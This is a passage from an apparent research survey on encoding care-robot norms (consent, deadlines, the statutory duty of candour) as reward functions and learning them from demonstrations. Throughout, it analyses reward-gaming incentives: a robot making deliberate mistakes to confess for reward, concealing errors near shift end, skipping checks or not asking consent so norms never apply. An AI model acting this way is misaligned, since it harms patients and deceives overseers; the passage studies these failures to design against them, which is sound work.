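A robot that asks permission for everything can still do wrong. Sarathy and colleagues note that a robot caring for older people would be a burden if it sought approval for every movement. Asking can also be offensive. In their example, a cleaner in a hospital room should clear away food containers that visitors have left, but should not even ask whether to throw out the patient's greeting cards.

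### Speech that leaves no trace

Suppose an engineer describes the state only by physical facts, such as where the robot is, which clothes it is holding, and how far the dressing has got. A patient's answer can change what the robot is permitted to do without changing any of these facts, as in the two rooms with half-washed patients. The robot's own speech causes a further problem.

Suppose the rule about the missing garment requires the robot to tell the user that her shirt is missing before it fetches another one. The robot can't do both at once, and speaking leaves the state unchanged. A deterministic stationary policy must therefore either fetch another shirt without telling her or keep telling her forever. Neither follows the rule, so no Markov reward on this state is sufficient.

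The engineer might try a bonus of $b$ for telling her. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that repeats the message at every step earns a discounted total of $10b$. If that exceeds the value of dressing her, the robot keeps repeating the message and she stays undressed. If the bonus is smaller, the robot may skip the message. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the robot has told her solves this problem, because the reward can then favour speaking before the bit is set and fetching the shirt afterwards.

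The same applies to a duty to explain. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), one rule requires a system to explain a change in its own behaviour within two minutes of making it. If the state includes the new behaviour but not the explanation, it is the same whether or not the system has met this duty.

### Deadlines and counters

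A robot can sometimes meet a deadline without a counter. It can obey R1 by telling the user about her meal as soon as it sees that mealtime has arrived and she is free. If it is helping her out of a chair at that moment, it needs one bit of memory to record that it still has to tell her, and it can do so as soon as its hands are free. A reward for speaking at the earliest opportunity would be enough to make the robot obey R1, but it would not represent the rule exactly, because R1 also permits waiting.

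The counter is necessary when the right action depends on how much time is left. Suppose the ward also forbids a robot to interrupt a wash unless it has to, and the current wash will take six more minutes. The robot should finish the wash if it has eight minutes left to deliver a message, but stop and deliver the message if it has only three. The patient, the basin and the "message owed" bit are the same in both cases, so a Markov reward defined on those facts alone cannot favour the right action in both. Adding a clock would help only if the robot also remembered when the time limit started.

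In an example from Feng and colleagues, whether two rules conflict depends on what has already happened. After a call for support, the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes. After a later event, it must not open them for the next 30 minutes. If the later event comes 10 minutes after the call, the ban covers all the time remaining, so the rules conflict. If it comes five minutes after the call, the robot can wait until the ban ends and still open the curtains in time.

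A robot can also miss a deadline because of how engineers order its tasks. Calinescu and colleagues describe a check on a candidate design in which the ALMI robot dealt with the ingredients it was fetching before it responded to a fall. The checker produced a sequence in which five minutes passed before the call, one minute more than R3 allows.

They also point out that consent may need renewing after days or weeks, while a robot reads its sensors and makes decisions in fractions of a second. If a robot took ten readings a second and counted down a week in those steps, the counter would have about six million values. Storing the time of the agreement and comparing it with a clock is much simpler.

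### Understanding that the robot cannot see

A patient who has understood an explanation may look and sound the same as one who has only nodded along. Giving the robot more memory does not help it tell them apart, because the difference depends on the patient's current state of mind, not just on past events.

Suppose that one in five patients who say "yes" are confused. Experienced carers notice this and explain again to those patients, but the records contain only the words and the actions. In the records, the same "yes" is followed by a wash four times in five and by a second explanation once in five. A maximum-entropy learner would copy those proportions and give the second explanation to a random fifth of patients. It would then wash 16 percent of the patients who say "yes" without their understanding. If the learner instead maximised a reward fitted to the more common choice, it would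 never explain twice, and would wash 20 percent without their understanding.

The robot can gather evidence by asking the patient to describe the procedure in her own words. Suppose that 95 percent of patients who have understood can do this, and 20 percent of those who haven't. A good answer then raises the probability that she has understood from 80 to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.95}{0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.2}=95\text{ percent}$$

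and a bad answer lowers it to 20 percent. The robot has to carry this probability forward and update it after each exchange, so it does need memory, but of a number that summarises its evidence and not of a plain fact.

Rewarding a robot for the visible sign of consent can make it less likely to obtain informed consent. For example, a brief, cheerful explanation might get 95 patients in 100 to agree, 50 of whom have understood, while a full explanation gets 80 to agree, 75 of whom have understood. A robot that earns a point for each "yes" will choose the brief explanation.

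Better sensors might help. The robot described in the Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)* checks the user's speech and face for signs of distress, though distress is not the same as confusion. Townsend and colleagues noted that the EU's AI Act, as then proposed, might require the user to be told about emotion recognition. If so, the robot would also need to remember that it had told the user.

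### One person's consent to one act

A robot asks each of five residents whether it may wash them, and starts washing only after it has asked them all. Four agree and one refuses. If the robot stores consent for the whole ward in a single bit, each answer overwrites the one before. It then washes all five residents if the last one it asked agreed, and nobody if the last one refused. If it asks them in random order, the resident who refused has a four in five chance of being washed anyway.

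Each resident therefore needs a separate consent record for each procedure. The record may also have to include who asked for consent. Under the NHS guide, a patient gives consent to the professional responsible for the treatment, so a "yes" to a nurse she knows may not also cover a robot.

### Counting the memory

Suppose that, for one resident and one procedure, consent has four possible statuses: the robot hasn't asked, or the resident has agreed, refused or said "not yet". Suppose the robot must also give her a message about the procedure within a ten-minute limit like the one in R1. In whole minutes, the deadline has eleven possible values: none running, or between one and ten minutes left. Any status can occur with any deadline value, which gives $4\times11=44$ combinations. The number of possible physical states multiplies this total further.

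| What the robot keeps track of | Joint combinations | Bits, with separate variables |
|---|---|---|
| one resident, one procedure | 44 | 6 |
| five residents, one procedure | $44^5=164{,}916{,}224$ | 30 |
| five residents, three procedures | $44^{15}\approx4.5\times10^{24}$ | 90 |

A learner that met a new joint combination every minute would take about 314 years to see all 165 million. Storing the current combination takes only 30 bits, because each of the five residents needs two bits for a consent status and four for a deadline. If the same rule applies to every resident, the reward can add up one term per resident using the same numbers for each, so it needs only 44 values for each physical situation.

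The robot can keep separate records for each resident, but planning is harder because it cannot always plan for each one separately. It can be in only one room at a time, so having to give one resident a message within three minutes affects whether it has time to finish washing another.

Written rules also specify what the robot must record. R3 names the fall, the person's assent and the call, so an engineer can leave out other facts, such as who brought the post that morning. An IRL learner with a full log of the ward has to infer from behaviour which facts matter. If the log contains 100 yes-or-no facts about the past and a norm depends on two of them, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If it depends on three, there are 161,700 possible sets. A computer can search that many, but the demonstrations may not distinguish between them. If carers always ask about washing and dressing together, and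 residents always give the same answer to both, a learner that remembers both answers still can't tell which one permits the wash.

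## Telling a patient after something has gone wrong

Some duties to communicate begin only after a failure of care. In England the main one is the statutory duty of candour, set out in Regulation 20 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014. It applies to health and care providers registered with the CQC.

The duty applies to a "notifiable safety incident". For an NHS body, this means an unintended or unexpected incident during care that, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, could result in, or appears to have resulted in, death, severe or moderate harm, or prolonged psychological harm.

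| Question | What Regulation 20 requires |
|---|---|
| Whom must the provider tell? | the patient, or someone lawfully acting for her if, for example, she has died or lacks capacity |
| When? | as soon as reasonably practicable after the provider becomes aware of the incident |
| What must it say, in person? | a true account of all the facts it knows, what further enquiries it thinks appropriate, and an apology |
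| What must follow? | reasonable support, a written record, and a written notification with the account, the results of any enquiries and an apology |
| What if she can't be reached or declines to talk? | the provider keeps a written record of its attempts |

Suppose a robot hands a patient her neighbour's tablets. She faints and breaks her hip, and by the next morning nothing in the room connects the fall with the tablets. The regulation requires the provider's representatives to speak to her in person, so the robot presumably can't do this itself. Its job is to report the mistake to a nurse. If it doesn't, the provider may never become aware of the incident, and the statutory duty may never begin.

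### Duties that begin with a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises because someone has breached another duty. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) identifies several in the Act. For example, if an authority finds that a body it designated is failing in its obligations, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The body's breach creates a duty for the authority, just as the robot's mistake creates one for the provider.

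Candour is a contrary-to-duty obligation only when the incident is itself a breach of the duty to give safe care, as with the tablets. The provider must also tell the patient about unexpected incidents that were nobody's fault, such as a reaction that no test could have predicted. An agent needs a record of the incident in both cases.

Such duties have troubled logicians since Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about them in 1963. His example, which *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) reproduces, concerns a man who ought to help his neighbours and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, but not if he stays at home. A care version has four sentences:

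1. The robot ought to give the patient the right tablets.
2. It ought to be that if the robot gives the right tablets, it does not report a mistake.
3. If the robot does not give the right tablets, it ought to report a mistake.
4. The robot does not give the right tablets.

The sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. Write $r$ for giving the right tablets, $t$ for reporting a mistake and $O$ for "it ought to be that". A natural translation is

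$$O\,r,\qquad O(r\rightarrow\neg t),\qquad \neg r\rightarrow O\,t,\qquad \neg r$$

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the axioms of standard deontic logic. In this logic, the first two formulas imply $O\,\neg t$, and the last two imply $O\,t$. But under another axiom, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so four sensible sentences lead to a contradiction.

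Rewriting the third sentence as $O(\neg r\rightarrow t)$ removes the contradiction but has an unacceptable result. The new formula follows from $O\,r$ alone, so it adds nothing, and the only remaining conclusion about reporting is $O\,\neg t$, which means that a robot that had just given the wrong tablets would have a duty not to report it.

Standard deontic logic defines obligations by what happens in perfect worlds, where there is no mistake to report. As *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains, a logic that only separates ideal worlds from the rest cannot show that a breach followed by the right response is better than a breach without one, because it does not rank the non-ideal worlds by how bad they are.

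A reward function can already rank outcomes by how bad they are. It can give 0 when the robot gives the right tablets, −4 when it makes a mistake and reports it, and −10 when it makes a mistake and conceals it. Chisholm's puzzle is therefore not an objection to rewards in general, but a designer still has to choose rewards that produce this ranking over time.

### Two ways to pay for the wrong thing

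One approach is to reward the robot at every step on which the sentence "if there was a mistake, the robot has reported it" is true. The sentence is true whenever there has been no mistake, so a robot with nothing to report is also rewarded.

That is harmless if the robot's work never ends. A reward of 1 when the sentence is true equals a constant 1, minus 1 when a mistake is unreported, and adding a constant to every step of an endless run changes no decision. The constant matters when the robot can influence how long a task lasts. Suppose the robot also earns 5 for finishing a wash, after which the run stops. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, finishing at once earns at most 6 and never finishing earns 10, so the robot leaves the patient in the bath.

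In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) saw learning agents get stuck in cycles for this reason. Their example is a merchant who collects wood and ore to sell at a market and must not take wood from trees. The merchant earns 50 for each resource collected and 100 for each one delivered, plus $r$ for every step without a violation. With $\gamma=0.9$, obeying the rule earns more than ignoring it only if $r$ exceeds 103.14. Finishing the journey earns more than loitering among bandits, pretending to escape, only if $r$ is below 59.99, so no value of $r$ favors both obeying the rule and finishing the journey.

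A second approach is to pay for the report itself. Suppose a mistake costs 4 and reporting it at the next step earns 5. A robot that makes a mistake on purpose and then confesses receives

$$-4+0.9\times5=0.5$$

This is more than the 0 the robot would get for handing out the right tablets. If it can repeat this every two steps, the total is $0.5/(1-0.81)$, or about 2.6. If the designer rewards any confession without checking whether there was a mistake, the robot can get 5 a step by confessing to mistakes it never made.

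A smaller bonus can work, but only within a narrow range. Suppose reporting a mistake lowers the robot's reward by $k$, because it takes time and interrupts other work. The robot will report only if the bonus exceeds $k$. If carelessness with the tablets saves time worth 3, the bonus must also stay below $k+1.11$, or the robot will get more reward by working carelessly and then confessing than by being careful. The designer would therefore need to know $k$ quite precisely.

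### A debt that grows until the robot reports

A more robust design adds one bit to the state that records whether there is an unreported mistake. The reward function subtracts 4 for the mistake itself and $d$ for every later step on which the robot stays silent. Reporting the mistake carries a one-time penalty of $k$ and clears the bit.

If the robot waits $n$ steps before reporting, the discounted cost from the first opportunity onwards is

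$$d\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^n k=(1-\gamma^n)\frac{d}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^n k$$

This is a weighted average of $k$, the cost of reporting at once, and $d/(1-\gamma)$, the cost of never reporting. The longer the robot waits, the more weight falls on the second. Reporting at once is therefore the unique best choice exactly when

$$d>(1-\gamma)k$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $k=20$, any $d$ above 2 is enough. The robot can't gain by making a deliberate mistake and then confessing, because the total penalty for doing so is now $4+0.9\times20=22$.

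The penalty shouldn't be so large that the robot abandons everything else to report. Suppose it is lifting another patient and needs five more steps to set her down safely. If letting go early would reduce its reward by 50, it finishes the lift first as long as $d$ is below about 14.2. So a value between 2 and 14.2 gives a rough version of "as soon as reasonably practicable".

If the penalties stop when the robot is switched off at the end of a shift, and $d=3$, staying silent for the last $n$ steps brings a total penalty of $30(1-0.9^n)$. For ten steps that is 19.5, slightly less than the 20 for reporting, so a robot that makes a mistake near the end of its shift says nothing. The designer can close this loophole by continuing the penalties into the next shift, or by imposing the full penalty of $3/(1-0.9)=30$ for any mistake still unreported at the end.

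Follow-up duties also affect how much memory is needed. If hospital software has to arrange both the conversation with the patient and the letter that follows it, and could send the letter one step later, its memory must distinguish three conditions.

| Condition | What begins it | What ends it | Penalty for each step of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing owed | the start, or a completed letter | an incident | 0 |
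| conversation owed | an incident | the conversation | $d_1$ |
| letter owed | the conversation | the letter | $d_2$ |

The first penalty, $d_1$, has to be large enough to account for every step that disclosure requires. If the conversation lowers the reward by 20 and the letter lowers it by 10, starting the process commits the software to a total discounted loss of $20+0.9\times10=29$. It then starts at once only if $d_1$ exceeds 2.9. A penalty of 2.5 would have been enough for the conversation alone, but the software never begins if the letter is also required.

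### What careful workers never show

An IRL learner would have to infer this kind of reward from behaviour. Suppose its state includes the record of mistakes and its reward class includes the penalty $d$, so it can represent the duty. Its training data cover a hundred shifts of excellent care, in which nobody gives out the wrong tablets.

Two candidate rewards both subtract 4 for a mistake, but only the first also subtracts 3 for every step the robot stays silent afterwards. Careful work earns 0 and is optimal under both, so the demonstrations fit them equally well. When the robot eventually makes a mistake by accident, it reports at once under the first reward, but under the second it stays silent to avoid the penalty of 20 for reporting.

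The demonstrations rule out a reward function that gives a bonus of 5 for reporting a mistake and no penalty for reporting, because careful workers would then have been passing up a net gain of 0.5 by avoiding mistakes. More generally, if a mistake carries a penalty of 4 and $V$ is the best total reward available afterwards, the workers' care implies that $-4+0.9V$ is at most 0. This limits how much reward can follow a mistake, but it doesn't show what a worker should do after one.

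The demonstrations don't determine this norm, and adding memory or using a richer reward class doesn't help. A system that infers explicit norms instead of rewards from the same hundred shifts also can't distinguish "whenever there is a mistake, the worker eventually reports it" from "whenever there is a mistake, the worker never reports it", because both are true of every shift without a mistake.

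Recording more shifts helps, but many are needed. If workers make one such mistake in a thousand shifts, there is an 82 percent chance that 200 recorded shifts contain none. It takes about 3,000 shifts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

The records may also be misleading. Suppose workers make ten mistakes and report six, and the log includes only reported mistakes. The learner's data contain six mistakes, all reported, and four shifts that look ordinary. The workers appear perfectly candid, although they concealed 40 percent of their mistakes.

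A hospital could stage mistakes in training exercises and record how experienced staff respond. But a nurse who reports immediately shows only that she considered silence worse than reporting in that exercise. To learn whether she would interrupt another patient's wash to report, the robot needs an exercise in which she has to choose between the two. The alternative is to write the duty down, as Regulation 20 already does for providers.

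### Forcing the mistake in a model

Engineers can at least check how a trained robot would behave after a breach. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) developed software for this in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They illustrate a contrary-to-duty obligation with an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full. If the cabinet isn't full, the agent ought to ensure that an order goes out next.

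They tested the idea on a simulated drone that carries medical cargo across a small grid in high wind, where each move succeeds 70 percent of the time. The drone's first duty was to reach a checkpoint on the next step with probability at least 0.7. If it slipped north towards a playground instead, its second duty was to return to its starting square on the following step with probability at least 0.6. To check the second duty, they forced the drone north and examined its best policy from there.

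The same procedure would identify a robot that stays silent after a mistake. An engineer sets the "unreported mistake" bit by hand and checks whether the learned policy reports the mistake. The check works even if no demonstrator ever made a mistake, because the policy still specifies an action for that state.

In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever all its optimal strategies guarantee, and its reward determines which strategies are optimal. A robot whose reward favours concealment would therefore have an "obligation" to conceal. A positive result does not establish an obligation in the ordinary sense, and someone else must supply the standard against which the check compares the robot's conduct.

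The second algorithm alters a policy that fails such a standard. The drone had to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75, but the policy with the highest reward, 142, almost never avoided it. One method raised that probability to nearly 1 but reduced the expected reward to just under 110. Another method raised the probability only when it was below the threshold and otherwise increased the reward. It kept the probability near 0.75, which means about one flight in four crosses the playground, and its expected reward was almost 120.

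One of their results also shows how missing memory can make a route worse. In a variant, the drone could cross the playground if it visited the checkpoint for a safety inspection. The best policy through the checkpoint was worth less than 40 because the drone couldn't change its behaviour after the inspection. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that this would have been the better route if the drone could have done so.

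Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, motivate a related method with a home-care robot. The robot is rewarded for finishing the shower, breakfast and medication reminder quickly. Under its norms, breakfast usually follows the shower, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over her coffee. The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies a constraint and changes one action at a time, accepting only changes that raise the reward and keep the probability of success high enough. They tested it on abstract models of four and six states, not on the robot. The algorithm can stop at a policy that no single change improves, even though a better one exists. With some random exploration, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs on one of the harder tests.

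When the constraint can no longer be met, the algorithm permits every action, because the choice makes no difference. This matters for candour because, if the constraint is "no wrong tablets before the end of the shift", it happens at the moment of the mistake, exactly when the duty to report begins. The designer needs a separate constraint for actions after the mistake.

That constraint must also apply from the moment of the mistake. Suppose a hospital requires a probability of at least 0.99 that a shift ends without an unreported mistake. A robot that makes a mistake in one shift out of a thousand and never reports it meets this requirement, with a probability of 0.999.

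### Supervisors and restraining bolts

Emery Neufeld and her colleagues at TU Wien have built several systems that give learning agents explicit norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes one called the *normative supervisor*, a module outside the agent. At each step it translates the current facts and the norms into a logic designed for rules with exceptions, and a theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid. The supervisor removes those actions and lets the agent choose among the rest. If every action breaks some norm, it allows only those that violate the norms least. The supervisor can therefore still guide a robot that has already done something wrong.

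In the 2022 paper, Neufeld uses the supervisor during training instead. The agent receives a punishment whenever the prover can show that its action was forbidden, and it learns to balance these punishments against its main task. The later work on restraining bolts criticises this method for needing a lot of computation and neglecting norms about time. To enforce a norm of candour, the prover would need the earlier mistake among its facts, so something other than the prover must store a record of it.

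Restraining bolts use automata to provide that memory. The original version rewards an agent for satisfying temporal-logic formulas, which is why the merchant stalled. The *normative restraining bolts* of Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan instead describe violations and penalize the agent when one occurs, so an agent with nothing to report does not benefit from prolonging its work.

Each norm has its own automaton and its own punishment, which matters for contrary-to-duty obligations, the duties that apply once another duty has been broken. An agent trained to satisfy the single formula "never give the wrong tablets, and report any mistake" fails permanently once it makes a mistake, so reporting it can't improve the agent's result. With separate punishments, the agent is punished for the mistake but can still avoid the punishment for concealing it.

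In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) adapt the bolts to neural networks and test them in Pac-Man. They distinguish two kinds of obligation that run over time. An *achievement* obligation requires something to happen at least once before a deadline, and its automaton returns to the start after a violation. A *maintenance* obligation requires something to hold at every step until a deadline, and its automaton goes back one step after a violation, so the agent can incur the punishment again.

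The choice between an achievement obligation and a maintenance obligation would greatly affect candour. Suppose reporting a mistake lowers the robot's reward by 20, the deadline is ten steps away, and missing it lowers the reward by 30. Under an achievement obligation, the robot has no incentive to report early, because discounting reduces the loss from reporting to 7.7 if it waits nine steps, until the last opportunity. If it misses the deadline, it is penalised once, the automaton stops tracking the mistake, and the robot has no further incentive to tell anyone. A maintenance obligation would require the robot to be reporting at every step until the nurse knows. This sounds odd, but it penalises each step of silence, as the penalty $d$ does.

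Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan acknowledge in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* that the 2024 version set punishments by trial and error and required retraining whenever the norms changed. They instead treat each norm as a separate objective, which lets them rank the norms. But a strict ranking lets the smallest risk to the top norm outweigh everything else, as it did with consent and speed. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler therefore allow a large improvement on a lower norm to outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one, and use sampling to search for suitable punishments.

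### Escaping the duty

Even a well-chosen punishment applies only when the norm does, so an agent may try to create conditions in which the norm doesn't apply. Alcaraz warns of this norm avoidance. In one of his examples, a tram must keep to the speed limit unless it is late. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, becomes late, and then speeds legally. He compares this to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners were allowed outside.

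In his terms, a norm is *defeated* when an exception applies to it. Acting against a defeated norm isn't a violation, but it counts as avoidance if the agent caused the exception when no legitimate goal required it, or if the agent could have reached its goal while fully complying.

A care robot can do something similar by not asking patients whether they want to be washed. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for each wash and a penalty of 100 for washing anyone who has refused, and 30 percent of patients refuse when asked. The robot averages 7 per patient if it always asks and respects the answer, but 10 if it never asks, because then nobody refuses. By not asking, it avoids breaking any rule about refusals but washes every patient who would have refused.

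A norm that requires consent before washing solves this problem, because the robot no longer benefits from a patient's silence. But exceptions can bring the problem back. If the robot may proceed when a patient is unable to answer, it can earn more reward by waiting until she is asleep.

The duty of candour begins only when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a robot can avoid the duty by not checking for mistakes. Suppose the designer penalises the robot only for mistakes it discovers, by 4 for the mistake and 20 for reporting it a step later. If one round of tablets in a hundred goes wrong and the discount factor is 0.9, checking a round carries an expected penalty of $0.01\times(4+0.9\times20)=0.22$. The robot will skip any check whose reward is less than that. The hospital could make checking a separate duty, or have someone else count the tablets.

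Alcaraz proposes three remedies, all of which rank objectives. The simplest puts minimising violations first, minimising non-compliance with norms the agent defeated second, and reward last. An agent counts as responsible for defeating a norm if another action would have made the defeat less likely. The second remedy also favours reaching goals by compliant routes, even when the agent did not create the exception. The third excuses an agent that created the exception while legitimately pursuing another goal.

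He compared them in six small examples.

| Method | Correct in |
|---|---|
| maximise reward | 1 of 6 |
| simplest remedy | 4 of 6 |
| with preference for compliant routes | 5 of 6 |
| with excuse for other legitimate goals | 6 of 6 |

The evidence is limited, since Alcaraz built the examples from his own definition and the outcome of every action in them is certain. He also acknowledges that the difference between the last two methods comes from a single example whose right answer is debatable.

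The simplest remedy gives the right result for the robot that doesn't ask if the norm is a general ban on washing with an exception for patients who haven't refused. The exception is certain to apply if the robot never asks, but applies with probability 0.7 if it does. The robot is therefore responsible for the exception when it doesn't ask, so washing a patient without asking counts against it, while washing her after she has agreed does not. Because reward comes last under this remedy, the robot asks and gets its reward of 7.

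The remedy depends on how the designer words the norm, though. If the designer writes the same norm as "if the patient has refused, do not wash her", then without a refusal no norm is in force for the robot to defeat. A robot that doesn't ask therefore complies fully, and the remedy detects nothing.

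## Experiments that learn a norm and its memory from demonstrations

In most of the repairs so far, someone who already knew the norm added the consent bit, the countdown or the record of an unreported mistake, and the learner only had to estimate the numbers. The objection to IRL is strongest when nobody can do this in advance and the learner has to work out from behaviour alone what to remember. Researchers have tried to solve this by searching for a temporal-logic formula, inferring a reward machine, and inferring obligations directly from the demonstrator's actions.

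### Searching for a formula

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a search for an LTL formula that explains a set of recorded trajectories. The learner has a model of how actions change the world and of which propositions are true in each state. Each candidate formula has its own automaton, which keeps track of the relevant history, so the choice of formula also determines what is remembered.

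A good formula has to fit the records, and it also has to rule something out. The formula "always true" fits every record, much as the zero reward makes every policy optimal. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore compare the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random, and measure both by their violation cost:

$$\mathrm{Viol}_\phi(\tau)=\min_{N:\ \tau\setminus N\models\phi}\ \sum_{t\in N}\gamma^t$$

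Here $N$ is a set of skipped steps, and $\tau\setminus N$, the rest of the trajectory $\tau$, must satisfy the formula $\phi$. A formula scores well if the demonstrations have a much lower cost than random behaviour. The formula "always true" gives zero cost for both, so it scores zero.

Suppose a patient says "stop" at step 4 and the worker washes her for the next twenty steps anyway. Under this measure, with $\gamma=0.9$, skipping all twenty steps of washing has a cost of 5.19. Skipping only the step on which she refused has a cost of 0.66, and leaves no refusal in the record to respect. The violation cost is the smaller number, and it would be the same if the washing had gone on for an hour. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, say that the measure assumes a violation is bad mainly because of how long it lasts, which they doubt is true of real moral norms.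 For this norm, the measure doesn't even track how long the violation lasts. It can still help a learner find the norm, because the violation cost is higher when a refusal is ignored than when it is respected, which has a cost of zero.

The method can score a formula in two ways. The state-based score uses only the states that the demonstrator visited. For the action-based score, the method first infers the automaton's probable condition at each step. It then collects the actions the demonstrator took in each combination of state and condition, and computes the violation cost of a policy that chooses randomly among those actions.

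The difference matters when people try to do something and fail. In one test, the agent is in either a good state or a bad one at each step. It reaches the good state one time in a hundred when it tries, and never when it doesn't. The demonstrator's norm is to always be in the good state, so it tries at every step, but it succeeds only once across three records of ten steps each. With the state-based score, 18 of 20 searches returned only "always false", which no behaviour can satisfy. With the action-based score, all 20 found the right formula. A nurse who keeps ringing a doctor who never answers is in a similar position, since she would seem not to care about reaching him if judged only by outcomes.

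In the other test, which has 77 states, a robot must vacuum until the room is clean, stopping to recharge its battery. The three demonstrations are identical and end with the room still dirty. The search never returned the true formula among its best candidates. Every run returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always clean again at some later point". Both are shorter than the true formula, and the second also fits the demonstrations slightly better.

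Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that these formulas describe the robot better than the one it was following, because they are simpler and produce the same behaviour. The behaviour is the same in this room, but it could differ if a second robot were also cleaning. A robot with the norm "vacuum until the room is clean" would have to keep vacuuming, while one with the norm "the room is always clean" could leave the work to the other robot. We can't tell from three identical records which norm the demonstrator had.

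They also acknowledge that a reward function could represent the norm in each test, and that IRL would probably find it faster. A reward for being in the good state, or for a clean room, would be enough. So neither test involves a norm that requires memory, although the ability to learn such norms is the method's main advantage over IRL.

### Why the search is slow

The search runs genetic programming on a population of 100 formulas for 50 generations, looking for formulas that no other formula beats on both length and fit. With the action-based score, the vacuuming test took about nine hours. The time for each round of the underlying calculation grows with the square of the number of states.

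Longer formulas are a bigger problem because the search tries only a tiny fraction of them. The consent norm from 2018 has 15 symbols and uses three propositions. These searches required every formula to start with "always", which leaves 1,520 possible formulas of five symbols and about 36 trillion of 15. One run tries roughly 5,000.

However, the search could find the 15 symbols in parts. "After a withdrawal, no care until the person consents" is half of the norm and has only eight symbols, which leaves about 1.6 million candidates. This half fits a careful demonstrator perfectly and random behaviour badly, so it should score well by itself. Genetic programming could then join it to the other half, although whether this would work in practice is unknown.

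The norm-inference experiment in the 2018 paper by Kasenberg and colleagues can't settle this, because it tested how well a formula describes reward-driven behaviour, not whether the search recovers a norm. It consisted of 50 trials with random rewards on a four-by-four grid with a slip probability of 0.2.

### Learning how much each norm matters

The 2017 method searches for a single formula, but people often have several conflicting norms. In their 2018 paper on norm conflict, Kasenberg and Scheutz take the formulas as given and learn only their weights. A trajectory's total cost is the weighted sum of its violation costs.

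The learner first estimates the demonstrator's policy by giving equal probability to every action the demonstrator took in a given combination of state and automaton conditions. It then computes a policy that strongly favours low-cost actions under trial weights. Finally, it adjusts the weights to reduce the relative entropy between the two policies, which measures how much they differ.

The test used a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and its goal is to spend its time in the good cell at the top left, but the cell in between is bad. Its route depends on how much more weight it gives to avoiding the bad cell than to being in the good one.

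| Agent's route | Ratio of weights that produces it | True ratio | Learned ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight through the bad cell | below 1.82 | 1 | 0.5 |
| through the centre | 1.82 to 9.5 | 3 | 2.1 |
| along the right-hand edge | 9.5 to 14 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| ignores the good cell | above 14 | 15.7 | no weight on the good cell |

In the first three cases, the learned weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the last case, the learner correctly gave up on the good cell but chose wrong actions in some states. The learner gave almost no weight to the two irrelevant norms that Kasenberg and Scheutz had included as distractions, except for one that got a weight of 0.066 in the last case.

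The learner can't recover the exact ratio, because every ratio within a range leads to the same route. This could matter if the robot moves to another ward. Suppose a robot there waits for consent only if its ratio is above 2.5. The demonstrator in the second case, with a ratio of 3, would wait, but the learner, with 2.1, would not, even though the two behaved identically on the grid.

The method also takes exponential time because the planner it builds on does, and Kasenberg and Scheutz say this makes it impractical on real systems.

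### Inferring memory from differences in behaviour

Someone who acts differently in the same situation depending on what happened earlier must be remembering some of it. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) presents an algorithm that uses this idea to learn reward machines.

Their learner has an accurate model of how actions change the world, and every state carries a label describing what is happening there, such as "room A". The demonstrator follows a reward machine whose rewards and current node (its internal state) are hidden from the learner. The learner does have the probability of each of the demonstrator's actions, for every state and every sequence of labels leading up to it. The algorithm has three steps.

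1. Find all pairs of label histories that end in the same state but lead to different action probabilities. The two histories in each pair must end in different nodes.
2. Find the smallest machine that keeps all of these pairs apart. The algorithm first tries one node, then two, and so on, using a solver for logical constraints.
3. Combine this machine with the original states and use ordinary IRL to find rewards that explain the demonstrator's behaviour.

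In the two-room example, the workers act differently in the same visible scene. A machine with one node can't account for this, so the learner needs a second. With two nodes, the learner separates situations that look the same but differ morally, a distinction that Arnold and colleagues thought had to come from outside IRL.

The robot in the 2018 consent example has six states. If each state has its own label, each node of a two-node machine needs a next node for each of the six labels, so there are $2^{12}=4{,}096$ possible machines. Suppose the demonstrator waits for consent before starting care, the person may signal at the very first step, and the learner is given how the demonstrator would act after any history, including one with a mistake in it. Histories of up to two steps then leave 128 possible machines, and histories of up to three steps leave only the consent automaton.

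Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length $|S|u^2$ are always enough, where $|S|$ is the number of states and the true machine has at most $u$ nodes. Suppose we run the true machine and a candidate side by side. The two machines and the world can be in at most $|S|u^2$ joint conditions. A longer history must repeat one of these, so we can cut out the loop between the repeats without changing where the history ends. If the candidate is ever wrong, it is therefore wrong on some history within the limit. For the consent example, the limit is $6\times2^2=24$ steps, although three are enough.

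The learner recovers a machine that is *policy-equivalent* to the true one, meaning that both lead to the same behaviour after every possible history in that environment. The two machines could still lead to different behaviour in other environments.

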